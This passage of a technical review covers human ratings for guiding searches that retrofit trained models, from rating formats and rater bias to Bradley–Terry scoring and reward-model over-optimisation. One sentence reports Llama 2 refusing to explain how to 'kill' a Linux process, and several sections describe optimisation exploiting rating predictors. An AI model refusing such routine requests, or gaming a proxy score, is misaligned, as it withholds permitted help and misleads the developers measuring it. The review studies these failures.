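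Testing every candidate on the same inputs reduces noise without requiring more ratings. Suppose differences in input difficulty give scores a standard deviation of 1 point, and all other causes add an independent standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 ratings per candidate on different inputs, the difference between two candidates' averages has a standard deviation of √(2·(1 + 1)/100), or 0.20 points. If both candidates answer the same inputs, the difficulty cancels out and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. Reaching 0.14 with different inputs would take twice as many ratings.

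### Scores, pairwise choices and accept-or-reject answers

Raters can score each output, choose the better of two, or accept or reject one. *Bridging the Gap* describes a general trade-off in which simpler formats are easier to collect but carry less information. Rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, which are hard to assign consistently and may not distinguish outputs of similar quality.

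Kreutzer and colleagues compared two formats directly, using 400 pairs of translations. Sixteen raters scored the 800 translations separately on a five-point scale, and 14 others saw them in pairs and chose one or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice, to show whether raters agreed with themselves. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

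| | Five-point scores | Five-point scores, standardised per rater | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Raters found pairwise choices slightly easier, but did not agree with each other more. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves, but with so few raters this difference could be due to chance. Adjusting the scores for each rater's habits, as described next, produced the best agreement between raters.

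All these figures are low, so one person's score for one translation means little. If α is treated as the reliability of a single rating, the average of k ratings has reliability

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about eight raters per translation with raw scores and six with standardised ones. Adding raters reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as a tendency to trust confident wording.

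Agreement also varies between tasks. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of choices between two language models' answers to 300 prompts. Two people guessing between two options would agree half the time, so this figure can't be compared directly with the translations' alpha of 0.24. If both options are equally common, 80% agreement is equivalent to 0.6 on a scale where chance is 0, which is still much higher.

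Bansal and colleagues tested whether scores and pairwise choices lead to the same conclusion. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. They then used the scores to work out which answer in each pair should have won. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods compared as follows:

| Scores and direct choices | Share of pairs |
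|---|---|
| Favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both rated the answers equal | 13.3% |
| One favoured an answer, the other rated them equal | 45.0% |
| Favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues stress that the methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but in most of these cases one method gave a tie. Ties were common partly because about 80% of answers scored above 4, and people often gave a perfect 7. When most outputs score near the top of the scale, the ratings can't distinguish good candidates from each other, and this problem is likely to grow as models improve.

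The choice of format may also explain less of the disagreement than it seems to, because the scores and choices appear to have come from different people, who would have disagreed somewhat anyway. The researchers compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, counting half an agreement when only one side called the answers equal, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, scores and choices agreed on 63.1% of pairs. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that switching formats added little to the disagreement between people.

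In their second experiment, Bansal and colleagues fitted one rating predictor to scores and another to choices, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each predictor then picked the best of 64 answers that a model had written to each of 553 prompts, and people compared the picks with answers from a reference model. When people made pairwise choices, the choice-based predictor's picks won 45.1% of comparisons and the score-based predictor's won 39.2%, against 33.9% for the model without a predictor. When people gave scores instead, the score-based predictor led by 0.7 points. That could easily be chance, but the choice-based predictor's 5.9-point lead had disappeared. A developer who collects ratings and tests the model in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

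Accept-or-reject answers suit products whose users face the same decision, such as whether to keep a picture. They give the least information when nearly every output gets the same answer. Suppose raters' opinions follow a bell curve and raters accept anything above a fixed point. Detecting a small improvement then takes about 1.6 times as many yes-or-no answers as exact scores if half of the outputs pass, and over six times as many if only 3% pass. In the astronaut test, 2.9% of the original model's images passed, so most answers added little information.

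Whatever the format, raters need a way to say they don't know. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends an "unsure" option, with no penalty for using it, because forced answers may not reflect a real preference. If many raters choose it, the question may be unclear.

### Strict and lenient raters

Some people rarely give a 5, while others rarely give less than a 4. Suppose that every rater prefers candidate Y to candidate X by exactly one point:

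| | Lenient raters | Strict raters |
|---|---|---|
| Score for X | 4 | 2 |
| Score for Y | 5 | 3 |

If four lenient raters and one strict rater happen to score X, its scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, which average 3.6. If one lenient rater and four strict ones score Y, its scores are 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3, which average 3.4. The developer keeps X because its average is higher, even though both lenient and strict raters prefer Y.

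Balanced assignment prevents this error. If the same three lenient and two strict raters score both candidates, X averages 3.2 and Y 4.2, which recovers the one-point difference. The raters can be different people, as long as each candidate gets the same mix of lenient and strict raters.

The developer can also correct the scores afterwards by standardising them for each rater:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

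Suppose the raters have also scored many other outputs. The lenient raters' scores average 4.5 and the strict raters' 2.5, and every rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. A lenient rater's 4 for X becomes −0.5, and so does a strict rater's 2. Every score for Y becomes +0.5. Y now scores higher than X regardless of who rated which candidate.

Standardisation needs enough scores from each rater to estimate their scoring habits. It also fails for a rater who gives everything the same score, because their standard deviation is zero. Chen and colleagues standardised their participants' stated priorities this way and had to leave out the 33 participants, out of 1,396, who had given all seven qualities the same importance.

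Standardising each rater's scores can also hide improvement during a search. Suppose one person rates only the early candidates, which deserve an average of 3, and another rates only the late ones, which deserve 4. After standardisation both sets average zero, so the late candidates look no better than the early ones. The developer can avoid this by including some of the original model's outputs in every batch and subtracting each rater's average score for those outputs from all of that rater's scores.

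Some raters are inconsistent rather than strict. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight raters whose five-point scores best matched their own earlier ones, agreement between raters rose from 0.28 to 0.51. But a translation system tuned on the filtered ratings reached 28.1 BLEU, the same as one tuned on all of them. Filtering by self-consistency is still safer than removing people who disagree with the majority, since a person with unusual tastes can be consistent.

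### Averages, thresholds and minorities

Even with reliable scores, the winner can depend on how the developer combines them. Suppose that five people rate candidates V and W:

| | Scores | Average | Share scoring at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3.8 | 40% |
| W | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 60% |

V has the higher average, but W satisfies more people if a score of 4 counts as satisfied. The average counts each step on the scale equally. The share of satisfied raters counts only the step from 3 to 4, so the lowest scores from W's two dissatisfied raters have the same effect as 3s. The share is the better objective if people discard anything below a 4 and a bad output does them no further harm. If a score of 1 means that the output misled somebody, the average is better, and a separate limit on the number of 1s may be better still.

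Averaging can also favour changes that make a minority much less satisfied. Suppose that 80 of 100 users want brief answers, 20 want full explanations, and both groups rate the original model 4.0. A new candidate gives briefer answers, so the first group's ratings rise by 0.5 and the second group's fall by 1.5. The overall average rises from 4.0 to 4.1, so the search keeps the change, although a fifth of users now rate the model 2.5. If only 5% of the raters had wanted full explanations, the average would have risen to 4.4. A majority vote protects the minority even less than an average does, because 80% of users would choose the new candidate however much the other 20% disliked it.

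Raters can disagree because they apply different standards, and not just because their ratings are noisy. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared language models that reason before answering with models that don't. One rater preferred the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most criteria, while another chose them 36.7% of the time overall. The researchers analysed how each rater's specific judgements related to their overall choice, and concluded that the raters were applying coherent but different standards. Averaging two such raters would give a result close to 50%, the same as for two people with no preference.

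If the developer knows which groups of users matter, they can report a score for each and reject candidates that make any group much worse off. Small groups need extra raters because an average over a few people is noisy. Learning individual tastes from ratings is harder. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people cared about features such as length, but the median participant had only six conversations, too few for good estimates. Using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of what people liked in general improved them by 1.11.

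### Turning pairwise choices into scores

Pairwise choices say which output won but not by how much, and each pair involves only two candidates. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into a score s for every candidate. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

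Only the difference between scores matters, so the developer can set the original model's score to zero. A computer then finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, by minimising

−Σ [ n_AB · log P(A over B) + n_BA · log P(B over A) ]

where n_AB is the number of times people chose A over B, and the sum runs over all pairs that people compared. For example, if people choose A over B 75% of the time, A's score is higher by log 3, or 1.10. If they choose B over C 60% of the time, B's score is higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. The model then predicts that people would choose A over C about 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

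Ties can be dropped or counted as half a win for each candidate. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before fitting their predictor, because its formula could not use them. Suppose that in 100 comparisons A wins 30, B wins 20 and 50 are ties. A's win rate is 60% if the ties are dropped and 55% if they count as half wins, which better reflects how close the candidates are.

A developer who suspects that raters favour length can add a term to the model, so that the odds of choosing A depend on s_A − s_B + β·(difference in length). The developer estimates β from how often longer answers win across all the pairs. Suppose that A wins 60% of comparisons, its answers are 100 words longer than B's, and β is 0.3 per 100 words. A's lead in score falls from 0.41 to 0.11, and the model predicts that A would win 53% of the time at equal length. The correction also removes any real benefit of the extra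 words from the scores, so it is safest where the developer knows that users don't need them.

A single score per candidate can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose that three equally large groups of users rank three candidates:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox. For example, two thirds of users may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If people compare each pair equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three candidates the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, although users split two to one.

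When preferences form a cycle, a search can end up back where it started. Suppose the program always keeps the winner of its latest comparison. Starting from A, it switches to C, then to B, then back to A, and records three improvements along the way. Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference prevents this, but the result then depends on which reference is used. C ranks above B when both are compared with A (C wins 67% of comparisons and B wins 33%), but A ranks above C when both are compared with B (A wins 67% and C wins 33%). Comparing the final candidate with several earlier ones, including the original model, would reveal the problem.

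### The number of judgements behind each score

A search that tests 50 candidates needs 50 scores. If people judge 300 outputs from each candidate, that takes 15,000 judgements, or 125 hours at 30 seconds each. With three raters per output, the total rises to 45,000 judgements. Pairwise choices can require many more, because 50 candidates form 1,225 pairs. Comparing every pair on 300 inputs would take 367,500 judgements, whereas comparing each candidate only with the original model would take 15,000.

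For a fixed number of judgements, it is usually better to rate many outputs once than a few outputs several times. If a candidate's outputs differ in quality with variance σ_o², and ratings of the same output differ with variance σ_r², the variance of the candidate's average is

σ_o²/m + σ_r²/(m·k)

where m is the number of outputs and k is the number of ratings for each. Suppose that both variances are 1 and the developer can afford 300 ratings. Rating 300 outputs once gives a standard deviation of 0.08 points, while rating 100 outputs three times gives 0.12. Several ratings per output are worthwhile when the candidate is itself a single output, such as one picture, or when the developer wants to measure agreement.

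The other way to save labour is to ask for one rating of the whole system. If somebody tries each candidate for ten minutes, 50 ratings take a little over eight hours. This kind of rating can also reflect faults that don't show in single outputs. A model that always tells the same good joke would score well if each rater saw one answer, but would soon annoy anyone who used it.

However, a person's verdict on a whole system is only as informative as the outputs they saw. Suppose a person sees 20 outputs from each of two candidates, one of which satisfies them 60% of the time and the other 65%. Even if they remember every output perfectly, they will favour the better candidate only about 63% of the time. Their standards may also drift as they judge 50 candidates.

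These counts are not directly comparable with the few dozen to few hundred numbers that Videau and colleagues say AfterLearnER needs, because each of their numbers may summarise many outputs. In work on human feedback, a number is typically one person's judgement of one output or pair. In the depth experiment, for instance, a run with 50 scores used 15,000 depth estimates. Some experiments also used more scores than the claimed range. The paper lists 1,000 for translating computer programs and 60,000 for playing the video game Doom.

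Computers produced all the scores in the four offline experiments, so none of the experiments tested whether people could supply such scores. It remains unclear whether a few hundred human ratings of whole systems would be precise enough to guide a retrofit.

AfterLearnER's claim to need little feedback is more convincing for image generation, where each candidate is a single picture that a person can judge at a glance. The 200 verdicts on cat pictures were 200 actual human judgements, as were another 200 on pictures of the astronaut. In the hair-colour trial, a user only had to pick five favourites from 15 images. But when so few judgements are needed, it is easy to rely on very few people. The researchers labelled the astronaut pictures themselves, so the search optimised for their own idea of a good picture.

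## Rating every candidate or predicting the ratings

After deciding how to turn ratings into a number, a developer still has to score each candidate in the search. People can rate every candidate, which keeps the objective tied to their real judgements, but they are slow and get tired. Alternatively, a predictor fitted to a limited set of ratings can score the candidates, which saves labour but means the search is again optimising a proxy for those judgements.

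Predicting the ratings can save a lot of time. In AfterLearnER's experiment with cat pictures, the search can try up to 1,000 latent variables for each picture. At five seconds per verdict, a person would need 83 minutes to judge that many candidates for one cat. At the same pace, the 200 verdicts used to train the decision tree would take 17 minutes, and the same tree can be used for every later cat.

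### Interactive evolution and tired users

Interactive evolution is the oldest way of having a person judge candidates during a search. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that drew branching figures from a short list of numbers. The program showed him several slightly altered copies of the current figure, he picked one, and the program made altered copies of that one. Researchers have since used this kind of loop to blend coffee to people's taste and to reconstruct a suspect's face from a witness's memory.

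Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of the field identified user fatigue as a central problem. A program can score thousands of candidates overnight, but a person may lose patience after rating a few screens of them, so interactive searches use small populations and few generations. People also judge less carefully as they tire, so the objective gets noisier as the search goes on.

If the quality of random candidates follows a bell curve, the best of 15 is on average 1.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. A person who looks at one screen of 15 pictures can therefore get more than half the gain available from 1,000, if they can recognise the best picture.

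Spreading the ratings over many people also reduces fatigue. The artist Karl Sims built an installation that used floor sensors to register which animated forms visitors preferred, and bred new forms from those. But the result reflects the group's combined taste, so this method suits a developer changing a model for everyone better than a user who wants a picture for themselves.

### Choosing the next comparison with preferential Bayesian optimisation

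Another way to save effort is to ask only about candidates whose ratings would be informative. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does this with pairwise choices. One round works as follows:

1. The program fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the choices so far. This gives every setting of the adjustable parameters an estimated appeal and a measure of uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings have similar appeal, so the uncertainty is small near settings that the person has already compared and large elsewhere.
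2. The program picks the next pair, typically the best setting so far and a challenger that has a reasonable chance of beating it.
3. The person sees both outputs and chooses one.
4. The program adds the choice to its data and updates its estimates.

Suppose the best setting so far has an estimated appeal of 1.0, which the program treats as certain. Challenger B has an estimate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and challenger C has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. B has the higher estimate but only a 2% chance of beating the current best, while C has a 27% chance. The program therefore picks C for the next comparison. If C loses, the program lowers its estimates for C and for similar settings.

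This method uses a rating predictor only to choose which candidates the person rates next. The person rates each promising candidate, and that rating corrects the predictor if it was wrong. Gaussian processes usually become less effective beyond a few dozen parameters, so the method would suit the speech synthesiser's two constants better than the thousands of numbers in an image generator's latent variable.

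### A decision tree that screens cat pictures

AfterLearnER's cat experiment relies more on its predictor because nobody rates the candidates during the search. Videau and colleagues used EG3D, which generates three-dimensional images of cats. Their published code lists 67 of the 200 rated pictures as bad.

The decision tree predicts the verdict from the latent variable rather than the picture, using tests such as whether the 40th number is above 0.3. With the settings in the code, the tree keeps splitting the examples until every group contains only good or only bad ones. It therefore predicts either 0 or 1, which can't show that one good cat is better than another.

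The researchers tried two search methods. Random search draws new latent variables until the tree predicts a good picture. Evolutionary search starts from one latent variable and looks for a small change that turns a "bad" prediction into a "good" one. Because it stays close to the starting point, it largely preserves the variety of the generator's cats. Random search could reduce that variety if, for instance, the tree had learned to reject most cats of one colour.

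People who did not work in computer science then compared cats from the original generator with cats from the retrofitted one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the retrofitted cat in 65% of 160 comparisons for the random-search version and 71% of 193 for the evolutionary version. Both figures are well above the 50% expected by chance, but they don't show that the evolutionary version worked better, because the two tests differed in two ways.

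In the random-search test, raters could answer "no preference", and the researchers left those answers out of the percentage. In the evolutionary test, raters had to choose. If raters had no preference in half of all pairs and had to guess on those, a result of 65% on the remaining pairs would fall to about 57% overall.

The evolutionary test also included only cats that the tree had predicted to be bad, which had the most room for improvement. If the tree rejects a third of all cats and leaves the rest alone, a 71% success rate on the rejected third means that about 24% of all cats look better, 10% look worse and 67% are unchanged. Counting each unchanged cat as half a win gives 57% again. Both calculations are based partly on guesses, but they show that the design of the tests could explain the whole difference between 65% and 71%.

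### Astronauts that still mostly failed

The astronaut experiment used the same approach on a harder problem. The generator was a latent diffusion model whose latent variable has 16,384 numbers (64 × 64 × 4). Videau and colleagues fitted a decision tree or a small neural network to their own 200 labels, which they had based largely on the crop. They then searched for a latent variable that this predictor accepted.

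Raters judged new pictures from the original model and from three retrofitted versions, in random order and without knowing the source. The counts below follow from the published percentages. The last column gives the approximate probability, by Fisher's exact test, of a difference at least as unlikely as the observed one if the version had no effect:

| Version | Predictor | Images rated | Images that passed | Satisfaction rate | p-value against original |
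|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 486 | 14 | 2.9% | |
| Random search | decision tree | 98 | 5 | 5.1% | 0.34 |
| Lengler (evolutionary) | decision tree | 180 | 10 | 5.6% | 0.11 |
| Discrete (1+1) (evolutionary) | neural network | 104 | 7 | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| All three retrofits | | 382 | 22 | 5.7% | 0.04 |

None of the three versions on its own is significantly better than the original at the 0.05 level. Videau and colleagues report significance only for the three pooled together. Pooling is a reasonable way to test whether this kind of retrofit helps at all, since the results for all three are in the same direction, but it doesn't show which of them works. The pooled gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points.

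The frequency of badly cropped images fell from about 97% to 94%, although the paper says that it "dramatically decreases". The change is still useful, because a user who wanted one acceptable picture would have needed about 17 attempts on average instead of 35.

The gain may have been small because the latent variable is so large. It has 16,384 numbers, so a predictor can find patterns that mean nothing. Even if none of the numbers affected the crop, the one that best matched the 200 labels would correlate with them at about 0.3 by chance. The predictor may also have had few good examples to learn from, only about six of the 200 if the training pictures were as bad as the test pictures. Videau and colleagues call it surprising that 200 examples were enough to learn anything.

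### Steering the generator with five clicks

To check that result, Videau and colleagues tested even less feedback from a single user. The user picked five favourites from 15 pictures, and a small neural network learned to separate the latent variables of these five from those of the other ten. They then searched for new latent variables whose pictures the network predicted the user would like.

The search started from a combination of parts of the favourites, made by a procedure called Voronoi crossover. The latent variable is a grid that roughly lines up with the picture, and the user's clicks mark points on the favourite pictures. Each cell of the new grid copies its numbers from the picture whose clicked point is nearest, but only if that point is nearer than all others by a factor r, drawn at random between 1 and 2. All other cells get fresh random numbers. With r at 1.5, a cell 10 units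 from the nearest click and 20 from the next copies the first picture, while a cell 10 units from the nearest and 14 from the next gets new noise. The new picture might take its left side from one favourite and its right side from another.

Besides the hair-colour trial, the researchers asked for pictures of well-known people fighting tentacles in a jungle. For a celebrity whom the generator already drew well, the number of successful pictures rose from 11 of 14 to 12 after one round of feedback and 13 after two, which could easily be chance. For a scientist, tentacles appeared in four or five of the first 15 pictures and in 10 of the 14 made after feedback. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the first count was four and 0.07 if it was five. The researchers also tried to make portraits of Medusa more realistic, but they showed the pictures without measuring the improvement.

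These trials suggest that a few clicks can steer a generator towards something it rarely draws. They don't show how much the rating predictor contributed, because crossover reuses pieces of pictures the user liked and might have produced more tentacles by itself. Comparing crossover with and without the predictor would show how much the predictor adds.

### When the predicted rating rises and quality falls

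In the cat experiment, the search stopped as soon as the tree predicted a good picture. If the tree predicts that about two thirds of random cats are good, this search selects no more strongly than picking the best of three pictures. A search that continues in order to find higher predicted ratings is more likely to find outputs that the predictor overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this happens. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first and second 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The predictor's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that people don't care about, which only the third answer has. The predicted scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the predictor ranks the two common answers correctly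 but gives the highest score to the rare third answer, which is the worst.

Optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

| Optimisation | Probability of answer 3 | Average predicted score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
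| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the model gives answer 1 more often and answer 2 less often, so people benefit. Then it switches to answer 3 and quality starts to fall, but the predicted score keeps rising. Testing the predictor on the model's usual answers would not reveal the problem either, because answer 3 rarely appears among them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many judgements to collect from people, so they used a rating predictor with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" predictor chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They fitted smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller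 predictors and checked the results with the gold one.

They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the predictor picks one, which is a simple form of black-box search. The other was reinforcement learning by policy gradient. They measured how far the optimised model had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution of answers and the original model's. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores closely followed

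R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking from 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83, picking from 150 gives the peak of 1.00, and picking from 60,000 gives 0.66. The largest search is then worse than the smallest.

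The best-of-n formula is unusually well supported, because Gao and colleagues proposed it using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. They attribute the shortfall to two main causes. The first is random error in the predictor, which makes the search partly select answers that were overrated by chance. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the predicted gain is real, but under the usual bell-curve assumptions quality still keeps rising. A fall in quality needs another cause, and they think the main one is that the search reaches outputs unlike those in the predictor's data. For example, longer answers may have been better among the original outputs, so the predictor keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

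More comparisons and larger predictors reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, but training on four times as many did. The 2,000-comparison threshold may not apply to AfterLearnER's 200 verdicts on cat pictures, because its tree had to judge only one kind of picture, while the language predictors had to handle many different instructions.

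### The same pattern in newer methods and image generators

Some later methods tune a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate rating predictor, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

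The side effects are easier to see in image generation. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the predicted rating and a separate measure of quality, PickScore, rose together early in training, but PickScore later stalled or fell. The predictor tended to favour pictures with people in them, and the generator sometimes added people nobody had asked for. The generator also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't call for a photograph. A user who wanted an empty landscape would notice the extra people at once, but a rating averaged over many prompts might hide the problem.

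*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) is closer to AfterLearnER, since it adjusts the latent variable rather than the generator's weights. When the search optimised only an automatic score for visual appeal, that score rose, but two other predictors of human preference that the search had not used fell steadily. Changing only the input therefore does not prevent over-optimisation.

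All these studies used a model in place of people to measure true quality, which made detailed curves possible. But that model can share a fault with the one that predicts ratings during the search, and a search that exploits the shared fault will appear to succeed. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, such as when raters choose an answer that only looks right. The real loss of satisfaction could therefore be larger than the curves show.

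### Three links that developers take for granted

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue that over-optimisation is part of a wider "objective mismatch". Chaudhari and colleagues use this term for the gap between the training loss and the user's goal, while Lambert and Calandra apply it to the stage after developers have replaced that loss with predicted ratings. They describe three components: the rating predictor, the model tuned on it, and the tests used to judge the tuned model. Developers improve each separately and assume that progress on one carries over to the others.

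Each link can fail. A predictor can match held-out choices well and still be a poor target for a search, as in the three-answer example. The choices may come from people whose needs differ from those of the eventual users. And a model can score higher with the predictor while losing abilities that the ratings never covered. Lambert and Calandra mention a version of Meta's chat model Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. They suggest that the predictor had scored cautious phrases too highly.

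They also report that predictors typically agree with at most 60–75% of held-out human choices. Some of the remaining disagreement is unavoidable, because people disagree with each other. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and make independent errors at the same rate, a perfect predictor would match one rater's choice 89% of the time, so a predictor at 70% could still improve a good deal. If raters agree less often, the same predictor may be closer to the highest accuracy possible. Its accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer has also measured how often people agree.

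*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, and its examples don't measure how often each link fails. The paper is still right that evidence from people is needed to show that the model is improving, because a rising predicted rating is only evidence that the search is working.

### How far a set of ratings can take the search

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing the best item from a collection whose qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain over a random choice is then at most

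σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with M comes from the limited number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and give no information about any others. Even with perfect knowledge, a search can't expect to do better than the best of the relevant answers. The best of m draws from a bell curve is roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average, so the gain grows slowly with M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

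To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues had a model with 70 billion parameters choose between answers to 1,000 prompts. They fitted smaller predictors to between 600 and 300,000 of these choices and measured the best gain each predictor made possible on 128 new prompts. For the smallest predictor, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The larger predictors fitted the square-root form somewhat better, at least when the choices contained no noise. The experiment is strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human choices.

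The rule is also a rough guide to how hard to search. Moving further than K ≈ log(pM) brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, where K is close to log n − 1, the number of answers to pick from should grow no faster than the number of comparisons. A developer with 200 ratings should be much more cautious about searching 100,000 candidates than one with 20,000 ratings. The rule doesn't give an exact limit, because nobody knows p for a real task.

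### Fresh ratings, short moves and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to collect new ratings of the search's current outputs. In the three-answer example, 100 ratings of the original model's answers would include about two of answer 3, too few to improve the predictor much. After moderate optimisation, at λ = 0.05, the same number would include about 23, so people's ratings could correct the predictor's mistake. Preferential Bayesian optimisation updates its predictor in this way after every comparison.

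For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that a developer who covers the distance d in k equal stages, fitting a new predictor for each, gains an extra β·d·log k. Three stages add 1.10βd, and a fourth adds only 0.29βd more. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which the team did not test.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated repeated rounds, again with a gold predictor in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust strategy, although it restricted the search more. A developer who can collect 600 ratings may therefore do better with three rounds of 200 than with one round of 600, as long as 200 are enough to fit a useful predictor.

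Another remedy is to keep candidates close to the original model, where the predictor has seen similar outputs. The evolutionary version of the cat experiment does this by changing the latent variable only slightly. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

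Other constraints may be more useful. In the 2025 experiment on latent variables, the researchers kept each variable statistically similar to the random noise the generator normally receives. Their method outperformed two earlier ones at every stage of the search, both on the score it optimised and on the two it didn't. No human raters confirmed the improvement.

Developers can also make the predictor harder to exploit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists ensembles among the available methods. An ensemble is a group of predictors fitted separately, and the search can avoid candidates for which their predictions differ. This helps against errors peculiar to one predictor, but not against a mistake that all of them learned from the same raters.

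Finally, the developer can stop the search before quality falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that stopping early limits the damage in image generators but doesn't remove its causes. The predictor's score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising, so people have to rate outputs from several stages of the search. With 100 ratings at each stage and satisfaction near 60%, the difference between two stages has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so these checks would reveal a collapse but could miss a decline of 5 points. If two stages are too close to separate, the earlier one is usually safer because the search has had less time to find outputs that the predictor overrates.

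## Choosing what to change in the model and how to search

The adjustable parameters determine which improvements a search can reach and how many scores it is likely to need. Videau and colleagues suggest keeping the set small but influential by looking for the fewest parameters such that every path from the model's input to its output passes through at least one of them.

### A few parameters on every path

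In one experiment, for example, the model translates computer programs. Its encoder turns a program into lists of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder writes the translation from those lists. All the decoder's information about the original program passes through the same 1,024 positions, so multiplying each position by an adjustable factor can affect every translation. If a developer instead adjusted 1,024 weights in one small part of the network, they might find that no setting made a visible difference, because most of the signal bypasses those weights.

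Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between a network's other layers, are good candidates for the same reason. They contain few weights, but all the data goes through them.

Developers can also use a low-rank update to change a large layer by adjusting only a few parameters. The update adds the product of two thin matrices, AB, to the layer's weight matrix, W. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million weights, while a single column A and a single row B have only 8,192 in total. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier black-box searches over low-rank updates with up to 1,600 parameters, and one search over a final layer with 325 parameters.

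The main options differ in what they can change:

| What the search adjusts | Example | What it can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input scaling | 6 numbers in the depth model | Everything the network computes | It can only rescale and shift the input |
| Output layer | 35 factors in a game player | Which actions the player favours | It can't change what the player notices |
| Rescaling layer | 1,024 factors in the program translator | How strongly each internal feature counts | It can't create a missing feature |
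| Low-rank update | Up to 1,600 numbers | How a layer combines its features | The number grows with each layer included |
| Latent input | 16,384 numbers in an image generator | One particular output | Each new output needs its own search |
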